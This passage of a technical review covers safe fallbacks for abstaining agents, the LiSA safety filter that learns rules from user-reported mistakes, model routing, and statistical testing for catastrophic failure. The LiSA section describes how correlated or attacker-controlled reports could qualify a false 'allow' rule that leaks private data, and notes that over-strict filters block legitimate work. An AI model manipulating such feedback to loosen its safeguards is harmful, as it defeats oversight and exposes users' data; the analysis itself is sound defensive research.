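Abstaining requires a safe fallback, which for Plaut can be any policy known to be safe. But whether a fallback is safe can depend on the situation. A car can stop safely in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. If stopping there causes a loss of 5 and driving on causes a loss of 3, an agent that assumes stopping causes no loss will choose the larger loss. The agent would also have to learn the loss from stopping, and trying it out could be catastrophic.

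If help is slow, the agent still needs a safe fallback while it waits. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor answers before the agent acts.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The 2025 algorithm must measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They reply that the agent doesn't need a full description of what makes two situations alike, only the distance to the nearest relevant situation in which it asked for help. But measuring that distance is still hard. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to treat the two as far apart, and the agent would need to know about the jump.

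The evidence from CoinRun is mixed. Disagreement among agents helped Kenton and colleagues predict lava, but an ensemble was among the methods that did no better than random in Plaut's test with the moved coin. The new levels in Kenton's study came from the same generator as the training levels, but moving a small coin is a different kind of change, which an ensemble may not detect.

In the best method in Plaut's comparison, the agent asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. The longer it went without finding the coin, the more likely it was to have received help. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

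### Two recent experiments

Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, tested an agent that calls a small language model (2 billion parameters) for help when its uncertainty is high. The agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The researchers trained its ordinary policy on 100 maps and tested it on others. They measured uncertainty by running the policy's network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the resulting action probabilities. They used a separate set of maps to choose the threshold for calling the helper, so the agent didn't learn it during play.

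When uncertainty crosses the threshold, the agent waits a limited time for a plan from a language model. The model proposes one action at a time, and the system simulates each action and checks the whole plan for safety. The agent then follows the plan to the end unless something unexpected happens. The researchers call the system PACT and compared it with ASK, which also consults a language model when uncertain, but about only one step at a time. The scores are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

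| Agent | 6 × 6 map | 6 × 6, slippery | 8 × 8 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

ASK scored slightly below the ordinary policy on all three types of map, so knowing when to ask helps little if the answers are poor. PACT did much better with a helper that was weak on its own, probably because it checked each plan in a simulation before acting. But the researchers wrote the simulation's rules by hand, and in a truly unfamiliar situation the rules may be unknown.

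The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of the uncertainty threshold. PACT's planner runs in the background even when the agent is confident, and the agent adopts a plan as soon as one is ready. The threshold only determines when the agent stops to wait. If no plan is ready by the end of the wait, control returns to the policy that was uncertain, which would be a poor fallback where a mistake could be catastrophic.

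Language-model agents can also stop without calling for help. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and others (2025), who gave 12 models 144 tasks involving software tools. Adding instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Another language model assigned the scores. The experiment did not test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the gain may have come partly from reminding the models about safety.

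## Language-model safety filters that trust a learned rule only after enough evidence

A language-model agent that stops when uncertain is still judging its own actions. Companies often add a separate safety filter, usually a second language model, that allows or refuses each request or action. But a general-purpose filter can't account for the privacy norms of every workplace. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that learns local norms from the mistakes its users report after release.

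Users report few mistakes, and some of their reports are wrong. LiSA therefore leaves its original filter unchanged and stores what it learns as written rules. It uses a general rule only once enough evidence supports it.

### From a reported mistake to a rule

The base filter is a small language model that answers "allow" or "refuse". At the end of each day, a larger model reads the day's reported mistakes and writes up to three broad rules, each with a recommended answer. One rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as event schedules.

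A broad rule lets a few reports cover many cases, but it can also cover cases it shouldn't. LiSA therefore also groups similar cases and looks for groups in which the right answer was sometimes "allow" and sometimes "refuse". For each mixed group, it writes narrow local rules that separate the two. In one group, for example, somebody tells others that a friend attended a public lecture, and the local rules distinguish ordinary public talks from events run by fringe groups with radical beliefs.

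When a new request arrives, LiSA goes through these steps:

1. It retrieves up to two broad rules and two local rules that are close in meaning to the request.
2. It discards any broad rule whose confidence score is below a threshold. Local rules skip this check.
3. If any rule remains, the base model receives it along with similar past cases. The model judges whether each rule applies and then decides. A narrow exception can override a broad rule.
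4. If no rule remains, the base filter decides alone, as it did before LiSA had learned anything.

Local rules are exempt from the check because they come from groups of cases with conflicting answers, and a score that penalises contradictions would remove the rules that describe the conflict. But two cases with conflicting answers are enough to form such a group, so a single mistaken report can create local rules that reach the model without any test of their evidence.

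### The confidence score

LiSA starts with a uniform prior over each broad rule's accuracy, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A report supports the rule if its correct answer matches the rule's, and contradicts it otherwise. After s supporting and c contradicting reports, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The confidence score is the 5% quantile of this posterior, so there is a 5% probability that the rule's true accuracy is lower.

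With no contradictions, the probability that the accuracy is below x is x^(s + 1). Setting this to 0.05 gives

confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

One success in one trial is weak evidence and therefore scores √0.05, or about 0.22, while twenty successes in twenty trials score about 0.87.

Kim and colleagues use this prior and quantile in their experiments, with a threshold of 0.55 for all broad rules.

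| Supports | Contradictions | Plain accuracy | Confidence | Used at 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.87 | Yes |

For records with up to five contradictions, a broad rule needs five supports, plus two more for each contradiction, to meet this threshold.

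A worthless rule that is right half the time has a 3% chance of starting with five successes in a row. Because LiSA updates the score as reports arrive, such a rule has about a 9% chance of qualifying at some point. LiSA's score does not account for these repeated checks, unlike the confidence sequences in CS-RNR.

Kim and colleagues prove that the expected error rate of a qualifying rule is at most (1 − threshold) + 5%. At a threshold of 0.55, this bound is 50%, no better than a coin flip. The bound is loose, since a rule with five supports and no contradictions has an expected error rate of 1/7, or about 14%. Both figures assume future cases resemble past ones.

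### Different thresholds for "allow" and "refuse"

LiSA can use separate thresholds for "allow" and "refuse" rules, because a wrong "allow" rule can leak private data, while a wrong "refuse" rule blocks legitimate work. If wrongly allowing a request is nine times as harmful as wrongly refusing it, the break-even calculation from the two-scenario example gives a threshold of 90%, so the filter should allow a request only when the probability that this is right is above that.

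A designer might then raise the "allow" threshold to 0.90 and leave the "refuse" threshold at 0.55. An "allow" rule would need 28 supports without a contradiction, and a "refuse" rule would still need five. Eight supports would be enough for an "allow" rule if the 90% requirement applied to the rule's average accuracy under the posterior, but applying it to a low quantile requires 20 more.

Kim and colleagues offer separate thresholds as an option but don't show that this works. In their simulations, the rules that survived usually reached high confidence within a few days, so they learned little from changing the thresholds.

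### Experiments with correct and incorrect feedback

The team simulated deployment on three sets of test cases. The cases in PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ concern whether sharing certain information is appropriate, and AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for AI agents. The filter handled 50 or 60 requests a day for five or ten days and received the correct answers only for the requests it misjudged. After each day, the team tested it on held-out cases built from different base scenarios.

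The methods compared with LiSA use other kinds of memory. AGrail keeps a safety checklist, Synapse retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank writes broad rules but has no local rules or confidence check. The table shows final macro F1, which averages performance on the "allow" and "refuse" cases and has a maximum of 1. In the last two columns, the team reversed some of the reported answers at random.

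| Method | Correct feedback | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Base filter alone | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

These figures are averages over the three sets and five runs, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the base filter. LiSA also came first on every set with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base filter.

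When the feedback was correct, the confidence check made little difference to the score. LiSA scored 0.959 without it, although its results varied more between runs. Removing the local rules lowered the score to 0.931. Using the much smaller Flash-Lite instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the rules had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.915, below ReasoningBank's.

The check became valuable when 20% of the reports were wrong. LiSA scored 0.854 with no check, 0.883 with a check on plain accuracy, and 0.917 with a check on the conservative score. A check on plain accuracy can't block a rule that has been supported once and never contradicted, however high the threshold, because the rule's accuracy is already 100%.

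The advantage over plain accuracy is 0.034, a little under twice its standard error if the runs were independent, so the evidence is suggestive. It is also unclear whether the Beta distribution itself matters, because at a threshold of 0.55 the score is almost the same as a minimum number of reports, which might have done equally well.

### How a good record can mislead

A rule's confidence score doesn't depend on the request being filtered. The rule about sharing public information ended with 170 supports, two contradictions and a confidence of 0.96. It would have the same score for a request much like the reported ones and for a new kind of request that merely uses similar words. The only protection against applying the rule to the wrong request is the base model's judgement about whether it applies.

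The held-out cases came from the same three collections as the requests LiSA learned from, so they are a mild test of this problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a harder test for filters that detect malicious prompts. It leaves one whole dataset out of training at a time and tests the filter on that dataset.

The formula also relies on crude counts. When LiSA writes a new broad rule, it counts every report from that day with the same correct answer as a support, whatever the report was about. Eight unrelated complaints about wrongly refused requests would give a new "allow" rule eight supports, enough to qualify the next morning. When LiSA merges similar rules, it adds their counts, so it can count the same report twice. This may be how one rule reached 170 supports even though no simulated run had more than 500 requests and LiSA received feedback only on its mistakes.

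Learning only from mistakes creates a further bias. Suppose the base filter wrongly refuses five requests to share a colleague's schedule and rightly refuses 50 others. Users report the five, and the resulting "allow" rule has a perfect record even if it would be wrong about the other 50. Evidence against the rule appears only after LiSA starts using it and somebody notices the harm. People whose requests are refused have a reason to complain, but a person whose data leaks may never find out, which is a good argument for a stricter threshold on "allow" rules.

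The reversed reports in the experiment were independent of one another, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not be. If five employees misunderstand a privacy rule in the same way, or one attacker controls five accounts, the resulting reports can be enough to qualify a false rule.

### When the base filter is unsafe

Returning to the base filter limits the damage from bad rules, but as with the agents that abstain, the decision is only as safe as the fallback. LiSA is most likely to lack a suitable rule when a request is unfamiliar, and the base filter may also be least reliable on such requests.

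Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UniGuard* that specialised filters can fail almost completely when the input format changes. PolicyGuard-4B, which detects breaches of a stated policy, had an F1 score of 87.6 out of 100 on its own benchmark but only 7.1 on logs of AI agents' actions. On those logs, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 45 percentage points on average, so a threshold on that confidence would have been little help.

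The team took a small general filter and trained it further on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a conversation and an agent's log. Its score on the agent logs rose from 9.8 to 66.4, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to 8. The filter still makes many mistakes, but because its confidence is now closer to its accuracy, it can pass low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger model.

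Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automatic checks examine every request to a Fable model. If a check flags a request, such as one about offensive cybersecurity or some areas of biology, a less capable Opus model with its own safeguards can answer instead. Neither model answers a few kinds of request, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

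Anthropic deliberately makes the checks broad, then narrows them using reports of requests blocked by mistake. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. That figure measures the gain in convenience, but doesn't show whether more harmful requests now reach Fable.

### Routing between specialists and a general model

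Customer service involves a similar choice, with lower stakes. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained some language models on a single customer-support task each and others on several. They scored each written answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained only to write chatbot responses scored 42.3 on that task and 18.1 on answering questions from a knowledge base. The same model trained on all four tasks in the group scored 42.1 and 39.8. Choosing the specialist over the model trained on all four tasks therefore gains 0.2 points when the router is right and loses 21.7 when the request is a knowledge-base question, so the router's confidence must be above about 99% for the specialist to be the better choice. The model had scored 49.0 on the knowledge-base questions before any of this training, so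 specialising damaged an ability it already had.

Laskar and colleagues partly reversed this damage by averaging a specialist's internal weights with those of the original model. For specialists built from the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on other tasks in the group by 6.9 points and lowered the score on their own tasks by 0.2. In a second group of datasets, specialists built from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 9.6 points on their own tasks and gained only 2.0 on the others.

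Where a company does use specialists, the router needs to recognise requests that suit none of them. In *ADAPT*, Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026) score how well a query matches each specialist's description. If the best score exceeds the median score by more than a set threshold, the query goes to the best-matching specialist. Otherwise it goes to a general service. They set the threshold so that about 90% of off-topic queries in a calibration set fall below it.

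The right threshold depends on the number of specialists, because the best of 14 scores usually stands out more than the best of three, even when no specialist is suitable. With 14 specialists, a threshold set for three sent 34% to 68% of off-topic queries to a specialist. Srun and colleagues therefore raise the threshold in proportion to the logarithm of the number of specialists. With 14, this sent 28 to 40 percentage points more of the off-topic queries to the general service, but 1 to 5 points fewer of the other queries to the correct specialist.

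Overall accuracy reflected little of the failure because off-topic queries made up only 300 of the 1,700 in the test. For one scoring model, the fixed threshold reduced accuracy from 69% to 66%, while the share of off-topic queries that reached the general service fell from 72% to 32%.

LiSA's growing memory could have a similar problem, because the closest of a thousand rules will often look more relevant than the closest of ten. Raising the threshold helps only up to a point, because no threshold can separate queries with the same score, and the scores for suitable and off-topic queries overlapped more as Srun and colleagues added specialists. They suggest, but have not yet tested, choosing a group of specialists first and then a specialist within it.

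## How to test for catastrophic failure on held-out mixtures of scenarios

An overall score can hide a failure in a small part of a test, as it did when most off-topic customer queries went to a specialist and accuracy fell by only three points. A test for catastrophic failure therefore needs a floor, a score that no run should fall below. Any run below the floor is a catastrophe, however good the other runs are. The test has six steps:

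1. Fix the floor before the first run, along with the highest acceptable catastrophe rate.
2. Choose what to hold out. This can be whole scenarios, combinations of familiar conditions, or the proportions in which scenarios occur.
3. Freeze the policy and its caution settings, such as loss limits, confidence thresholds and the fallback.
4. Run the policy a planned number of times in each scenario, alongside simple alternatives such as a generalist and a policy that always refuses.
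5. Report the results for every scenario, including any that look like flukes.
6. Rerun the worst scenarios on fresh seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random events.

The floor should apply to single runs, because an average such as the 66 points in the cooking game could include some games in which nobody served any soup. The tester also has to set the floor before seeing any scores, because a tester who has already seen a lowest score of 12 may be tempted to set it at 10.

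Test results recorded during training are a poor substitute for running the frozen policy. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated tests recorded while an agent was learning to park a car, this time using the finished agent. More than half of the recorded failures became successes, and 20 successes became failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that even changing how often a controller acts, or how much recent history it sees, changes the system under test.

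### Choosing what to hold out

The mildest test changes only the proportions of the scenarios. A delivery robot that spent 30% of its practice days on ice might face ice on 80% of test days, but it has seen both surfaces before. A harder test holds out combinations, such as an icy slope for a robot that has practised on flat ice and dry slopes. Holding out whole scenarios is usually harder still, as with the two poker programs from other research groups.

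Four conditions with three settings each give 81 combinations, and the number grows quickly as conditions are added. Software testers have the same problem and use combinatorial designs, as *Where World Models Break* (2026) notes. Nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings from different conditions, but they can miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once.

Testers are bad at guessing which changes will do harm. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, changed the colours in five simulated robot tasks. A lime-green can on a beige floor badly reduced one policy's performance, and a tan square reduced another's. Changing the colour of a cube made little difference in two other tasks. A test should therefore include some changes that the designers expect to be harmless.

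A single choice of held-out scenarios may be unusually easy or hard, so it helps to repeat the test with others. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, with measurements of how carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy pass between ecosystems and the air. They used data from some regions to compress the measurements into two combined variables, then checked how much of the variation these preserved in the other regions. Across 20 splits, a minimax-regret method preserved more variation in the worst held-out region than pooling the data did, with a median improvement of 16.6%. Average performance in the training regions fell by a median of 7.5%.

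Fries and colleagues also prove that their worst-case methods remain worst-case optimal for every mixture of the training regions, though some of the methods need rescaling first. This holds because their objective depends on the data only through variances and correlations, which combine in proportion to each region's weight in the mixture. A held-out region may not resemble any such mixture, so the test covers cases that the theorem doesn't.

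The held-out scenarios must stay out of tuning as well as training. A designer who needs examples to set a confidence threshold should use a separate calibration set. Once a team adjusts the policy based on test results, those scenarios have become tuning data, and the team needs new ones to test the next version.

### Mixtures across runs, within a run and over time

If each run takes place in one scenario, the tester can calculate the failure rate for a mixture by reweighting the single-scenario results, without new runs. Suppose a robot falls in 0.1% of runs on dry pavement and 4% of runs on ice. If 80% of runs are on ice and the rest are on dry pavement, it will fall in 3.22% of them.

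This calculation fails if the policy carries memory from one run to the next. For example, a safety filter that has learned rules from a hospital's reports may treat a bank's requests differently afterwards. In that case, the tester has to reset the memory before each run or treat the whole sequence of runs as a single run.

When scenarios combine within a run, reweighting doesn't work even for a policy without memory. Suppose an agent works with two partners and scores 100 if both are familiar and 60 if both are strangers. Averaging these scores gives 80 for one of each, but if familiar partners pass on the right and strangers on the left, the agent may keep colliding with one of them and score only 20. The resident and visitor tests of Leibo and colleagues are mixtures like this, since the tested agents share each game with strangers. An agent with seven partners can face anywhere from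 zero to seven strangers, and each number needs its own runs.

When conditions change during a run, a test also has to account for when they change and in which direction. Many of the adaptive robot's failures happened at these changes, such as when it first stepped onto foam or a slippery whiteboard. The controller estimates conditions from about the last third of a second of history, so at its commanded speed of one metre per second, the robot covers about 30 cm before that history contains only the new surface. A robot that walks well when it starts on foam may therefore still fall when it steps onto foam from solid ground.

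Queeney and colleagues also tested a mid-run change in simulation by adding a 9 kg load after ten seconds. They averaged the weight given to the adaptive gait over all time steps and over the quarter of time steps where it was lowest. The second average matters because a short period of high uncertainty barely affects the average over a 20-second run. A fuller test would also vary when the load is added and include removing it, because removing a load can unbalance a robot too.

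### When the worst tail is in a mixture

For an average score, the worst mixture across runs is always a single scenario. This isn't true of CVaR, the average over the worst share of runs. Suppose a policy scores 0 in 5% of runs in scenario A and 10 in the rest, and always scores 5 in scenario B. In A, the worst 10% of runs consist of equal numbers of zeros and tens, so the 10% CVaR is 5. In B it is also 5. In an even mixture it is lower than in either:

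| Share of runs in A | Runs scoring 0 | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.75 |
| 80% | 4.0% | 3.00 |
| 94.7% | 4.7% | 2.63 |
| 98% | 4.9% | 4.10 |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.00 |

In the even mixture, zeros make up a quarter of the worst 10% and fives make up the rest, so the CVaR is 3.75. The CVaR is lowest at about 95% A, where there are just enough runs in B to replace all the tens in the worst 10%. A tester who required a CVaR of at least 4 would pass the policy in A and in B but fail it on most mixtures of the two.

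A mixture's CVaR can never be higher than the weighted average of its scenarios' CVaRs. The worst 10% of runs from each scenario together make up 10% of the mixture, and their average score is that weighted average. The worst 10% of the whole mixture must have the same average score or a lower one. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) gives the general result for a large class of risk measures. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) gives the intuition that throwing a die to choose between two models adds variability.

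The tester can still work from single-scenario runs, but has to keep the score of every run. To find the CVaR of a mixture, the tester gives each run its scenario's weight, sorts all the runs by score and averages the worst 10%. The CVaR has no false low points as the weights change, so a simple downhill search will find the worst mixture.

The catastrophe rate, the share of runs below the floor, is easier to handle because it is an ordinary average. If the floor is 1, the rate is 5% in A and zero in B, and the rate for every mixture falls between them. The worst mixture for CVaR can therefore differ from the worst mixture for the catastrophe rate.

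### How many runs are enough

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent run, it gets through n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and more if the plan allows for some failures.

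| Failures seen in n runs | Approximate 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 |

The tester has to choose a row before the runs begin. Someone who sees one failure in 299 runs can't continue to 473 and use the next row, because that gives the policy two chances to pass.

The 18% upper bound on GRAM's failure rate comes from the exact formula with n = 15. It applies only to an equal mixture of the three difficult courses, because the robot walked each course five times. Five successes in five trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% on any one course.

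There is a one-in-nine chance that all three failures would fall to the robust policy by luck. Fisher's exact test also counts the opposite split, where all three fall to the other policy, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22. The p-value would have been below the usual cut-off of 0.05 only if the robust policy had failed at least five times instead of three. If the same success rates had held over 30 trials per policy, the p-value would have been about 0.02.

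Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The survey also warns that robot trials that share a setup, an operator or a continuous session may not be independent. If a worn motor affects every trial in an afternoon, 15 trials provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

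Spreading runs over many scenarios gives a tight bound on the failure rate for the mixture but a loose one for each scenario. Suppose a policy has no failures in 100 scenarios with 30 runs each. The failure rate for an equal mixture is then at most about 0.1%, but the rate in any one scenario could be nearly 10%. If most runs after release take place in one scenario, the relevant bound is the one near 10%.

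Some tests let a researcher stop early without raising the chance of a false result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one for comparing two robot policies, which needs fewer trials when one policy is clearly better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to scores that carry more information than success or failure. These tests can't do much to reduce the 300 clean runs, because showing that failures are rare takes many runs however well the policy performs.

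### What a bound assumes about new scenarios

Vincent and colleagues applied bounds of this kind to a real robot trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. They ran 50 trials with another red object in view and 50 with other objects that weren't red.

| Setting | Successes | Lower bound on the success rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Another red object | 4 of 50 | 3.5% |
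| Other objects, none red | 38 of 50 | 64.1% |

A user who needed a 60% success rate could use the robot in the second setting but not in the first. The bounds are about as tight as 50 trials allow, and on average they fall short of the true rate by at most 12 percentage points. They are still much too loose for a safety claim, since a success rate of 64.1% means a failure rate of nearly 36%.

The method needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, but it assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions before the first trial. They warn against carrying on until enough trials succeed, and against testing while the daylight fades. The bound also holds only for the setting tested, so the 38 successes provide no guarantee for a table with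 a red object on it.

The team also gives a bound on the whole distribution of scores, which covers the average and every part of the tail at once. It is less useful for rare disasters. With 50 runs, the true share of low scores could be up to 17 percentage points higher than the share the tester saw. A 10% CVaR depends only on the lowest 10% of scores, so its guaranteed value is the lowest possible score. The guarantee becomes informative only after about 150 runs. If the tester fixes a single floor in advance, counting the scores below it gives a much tighter bound on the failure rate, about 6% after 50 runs with no failures.

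*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that train on some scenarios and give probabilistic safety guarantees, under several definitions of safety, for scenarios the agent has never seen. The guarantees assume that the new scenarios come from the same distribution as the training scenarios. This suits a game whose levels all come from one generator, but the guarantees don't cover levels from a new generator or scenarios that an opponent chooses in order to cause harm.

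For a claim about new scenarios, the number of scenarios tested matters more than the number of runs. Suppose a tester draws 100 scenarios at random and establishes that the policy is safe in all of them. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the scenarios from that source are unsafe. If the tester draws only ten scenarios and runs each a hundred times, the bound is 26%, because the extra runs provide no information about scenarios the tester never drew.

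### Estimating failures too rare to count

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. To measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%, a tester needs roughly ten million runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing risky scenarios more often, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose a policy fails only on one kind of road, which makes up 1% of runs, and fails there 10% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary runs produce about one failure. A tester who puts half the runs on that road sees about 50 failures. The tester then weights each failure by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, because the road is 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary runs. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. Its typical error is about 14% of the true rate, compared with about 100% for ordinary runs.

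A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can search for them first. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in language models that solve school maths problems. They turned each problem into a template with about 100,000 versions by changing the names and numbers. The model answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority vote was wrong.

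The failures were heavily concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. The team therefore drew versions of a problem at random, raised the probability of the names and numbers that appeared in failures, and repeated this for ten rounds. They then estimated the failure rate with importance sampling.

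In the best case, this method reached the same precision as uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs. The reduction was usually much smaller, between 1 and 17 times, and there was almost none where failures were common and spread out. The estimates still showed differences between models that would look equal on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, although both were more than 99.9% accurate. Where a model never failed in a million runs, the team reported a failure rate of at most 0.00053% instead of zero.

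If the search finds one cluster of failures and misses another, importance sampling can produce an estimate that is too low but looks precise. To reduce this risk, the team drew between 10% and 50% of the sample from the original distribution. At 10%, a failing region that makes up one in 100,000 inputs would still appear only about once in a million runs. Importance sampling also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs in use, which may be unknown for a policy entering new conditions.

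### Searching for scenarios that make the policy fail

An adversarial search looks for failures but does not estimate how common they are. It is most useful for combinations within a run and for changes over time, because there are too many to test them all.

Xu and colleagues built a search that can reject most candidate scenarios without running them in the simulator. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, on the records from an agent's own training. For each new parking layout or stretch of road, the model predicts several possible runs and estimates the chance of failure. They then used the real simulator to run the 50 candidates with the highest estimated chance of failure, and counted the failures that were not already in the training records.

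| Agent | DreamTest | Best other failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Car parking among other cars | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid trying to stay upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Car following a road by camera | 12.2 | 6.8 |

These are averages over ten repetitions, and the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing did much worse, averaging 0.5 new failures in 50 parking tests. A tester who ran 50 random layouts would often have seen no failures and might have concluded the agent was fairly safe.

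DreamTest found failures in 29% of the parking layouts its search chose, but the finished agent failed in only 1.4% of the layouts from its training records. Reports should give the two figures separately and not treat the search result as a failure rate.

The number of failures can also overstate how much a search has discovered. One version of the search started from known failures and altered them slightly. On the road-following task, it produced about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were on exactly the same roads as known failures. When failures were grouped by how the car left the road, this version found about one group per repetition, while the version that simply ranked new roads found nearly five.

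An adversary that knows how the policy works can find failures more often than one that doesn't. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), an agent named Alice studies the program that controls a robot, looks for its hidden assumptions and proposes tasks that break them. In the first round, 56.0% of Alice's tasks caused at least two failures in three trials. Random changes did so 18.8% of the time, and a version of Alice that saw only records of the robot's behaviour did so 26.4% of the time.

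A powerful search may also find scenarios that could never occur, or scenarios in which every policy fails. *Where World Models Break* addresses the impossible scenarios by restricting the search to valid inputs. To identify scenarios in which every policy fails, the tester can run other policies in the same scenario. If the best of them also falls below the floor, that may be a reason to keep the agent away from such conditions.

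### Why the worst result needs fresh runs

The lowest of many noisy averages is usually lower than the true worst case. Suppose a policy has a true average score of 50 in each of 100 scenarios, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20. With ten runs per scenario, each measured average has a standard error of 6.3. The lowest of the 100 measured averages will typically be about 34, so a tester who reported it as the worst case would be about 16 points too low because of noise alone.

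Fresh runs remove this bias because the tester chose the scenario before seeing them. A hundred new runs in the apparently worst scenario would give an average close to 50, with a standard error of 2. The new average has to exclude the old runs, because the tester used them to choose the scenario.

The tester should rerun all ten of the lowest-scoring scenarios, not only the lowest, and the first pass needs enough runs to make it likely that the hard scenarios are among those ten. Suppose one scenario really is harder, with a true average of 42. After ten runs of each scenario, it will be among the ten lowest only about half the time, because many ordinary scenarios will have scored low by chance. After 40 runs of each, it will be among the ten lowest about 90% of the time.

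A catastrophic failure stays in the report even if reruns don't reproduce it. If a robot falls off a cliff in the first pass but not in the next hundred runs, the new runs can correct the average and give an unbiased estimate of how often it falls in that scenario, but the report still includes the original fall. *Where World Models Break* checks each failure on new seeds and on slightly altered inputs. The altered inputs show whether the failure is a single bad point or part of a larger dangerous area.

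### Which measures to report together

Different measures can favour different policies in the same test. The policy from the CVaR example scores 0 in 5% of runs in A and 10 in the rest, and always scores 5 in B. A more cautious policy scores 4 in every run. In this example, the best possible scores are 10 in A and 8 in B, the floor is 1, and A is the familiar scenario.

| Measure | First policy | Cautious policy |
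|---|---|---|
| Average over an even mixture | 7.25 | 4 |
| Average in the worst scenario | 5 (in B) | 4 (in both) |
| Largest regret | 3 (in B) | 6 (in A) |
| 10% CVaR in either scenario | 5 | 4 |
| 10% CVaR in the worst mixture | 2.6 | 4 |
| Highest catastrophe rate | 5% (in A) | 0% |
| Average in familiar conditions | 9.5 | 4 |

The first policy looks better on five of the seven measures. All its catastrophes happen in A, where its average is almost perfect, but its worst average and its largest regret are both in B. A tester who used those two measures to find the dangerous scenario would wrongly pick B.

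The tester should report the catastrophe rate with a confidence interval. If each policy had 300 runs in A, the first might fail 15 times, giving an upper bound of about 7.6%, while the cautious policy's upper bound would be 1%. If the highest acceptable rate is 1%, only the cautious policy passes. The tester should apply this limit first and then use the other measures to choose among the policies that pass. Otherwise a high average could offset a catastrophe. The other measures are still necessary because a policy that refuses everything would also pass.

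The last row shows that caution lowered performance by 5.5 points in the conditions the agent knows best. A success rate alone may not reveal such a loss. On four easier courses, all three of the walking robot's policies succeeded in every trial, but their average times ranged from 8.2 to 9.4 seconds.

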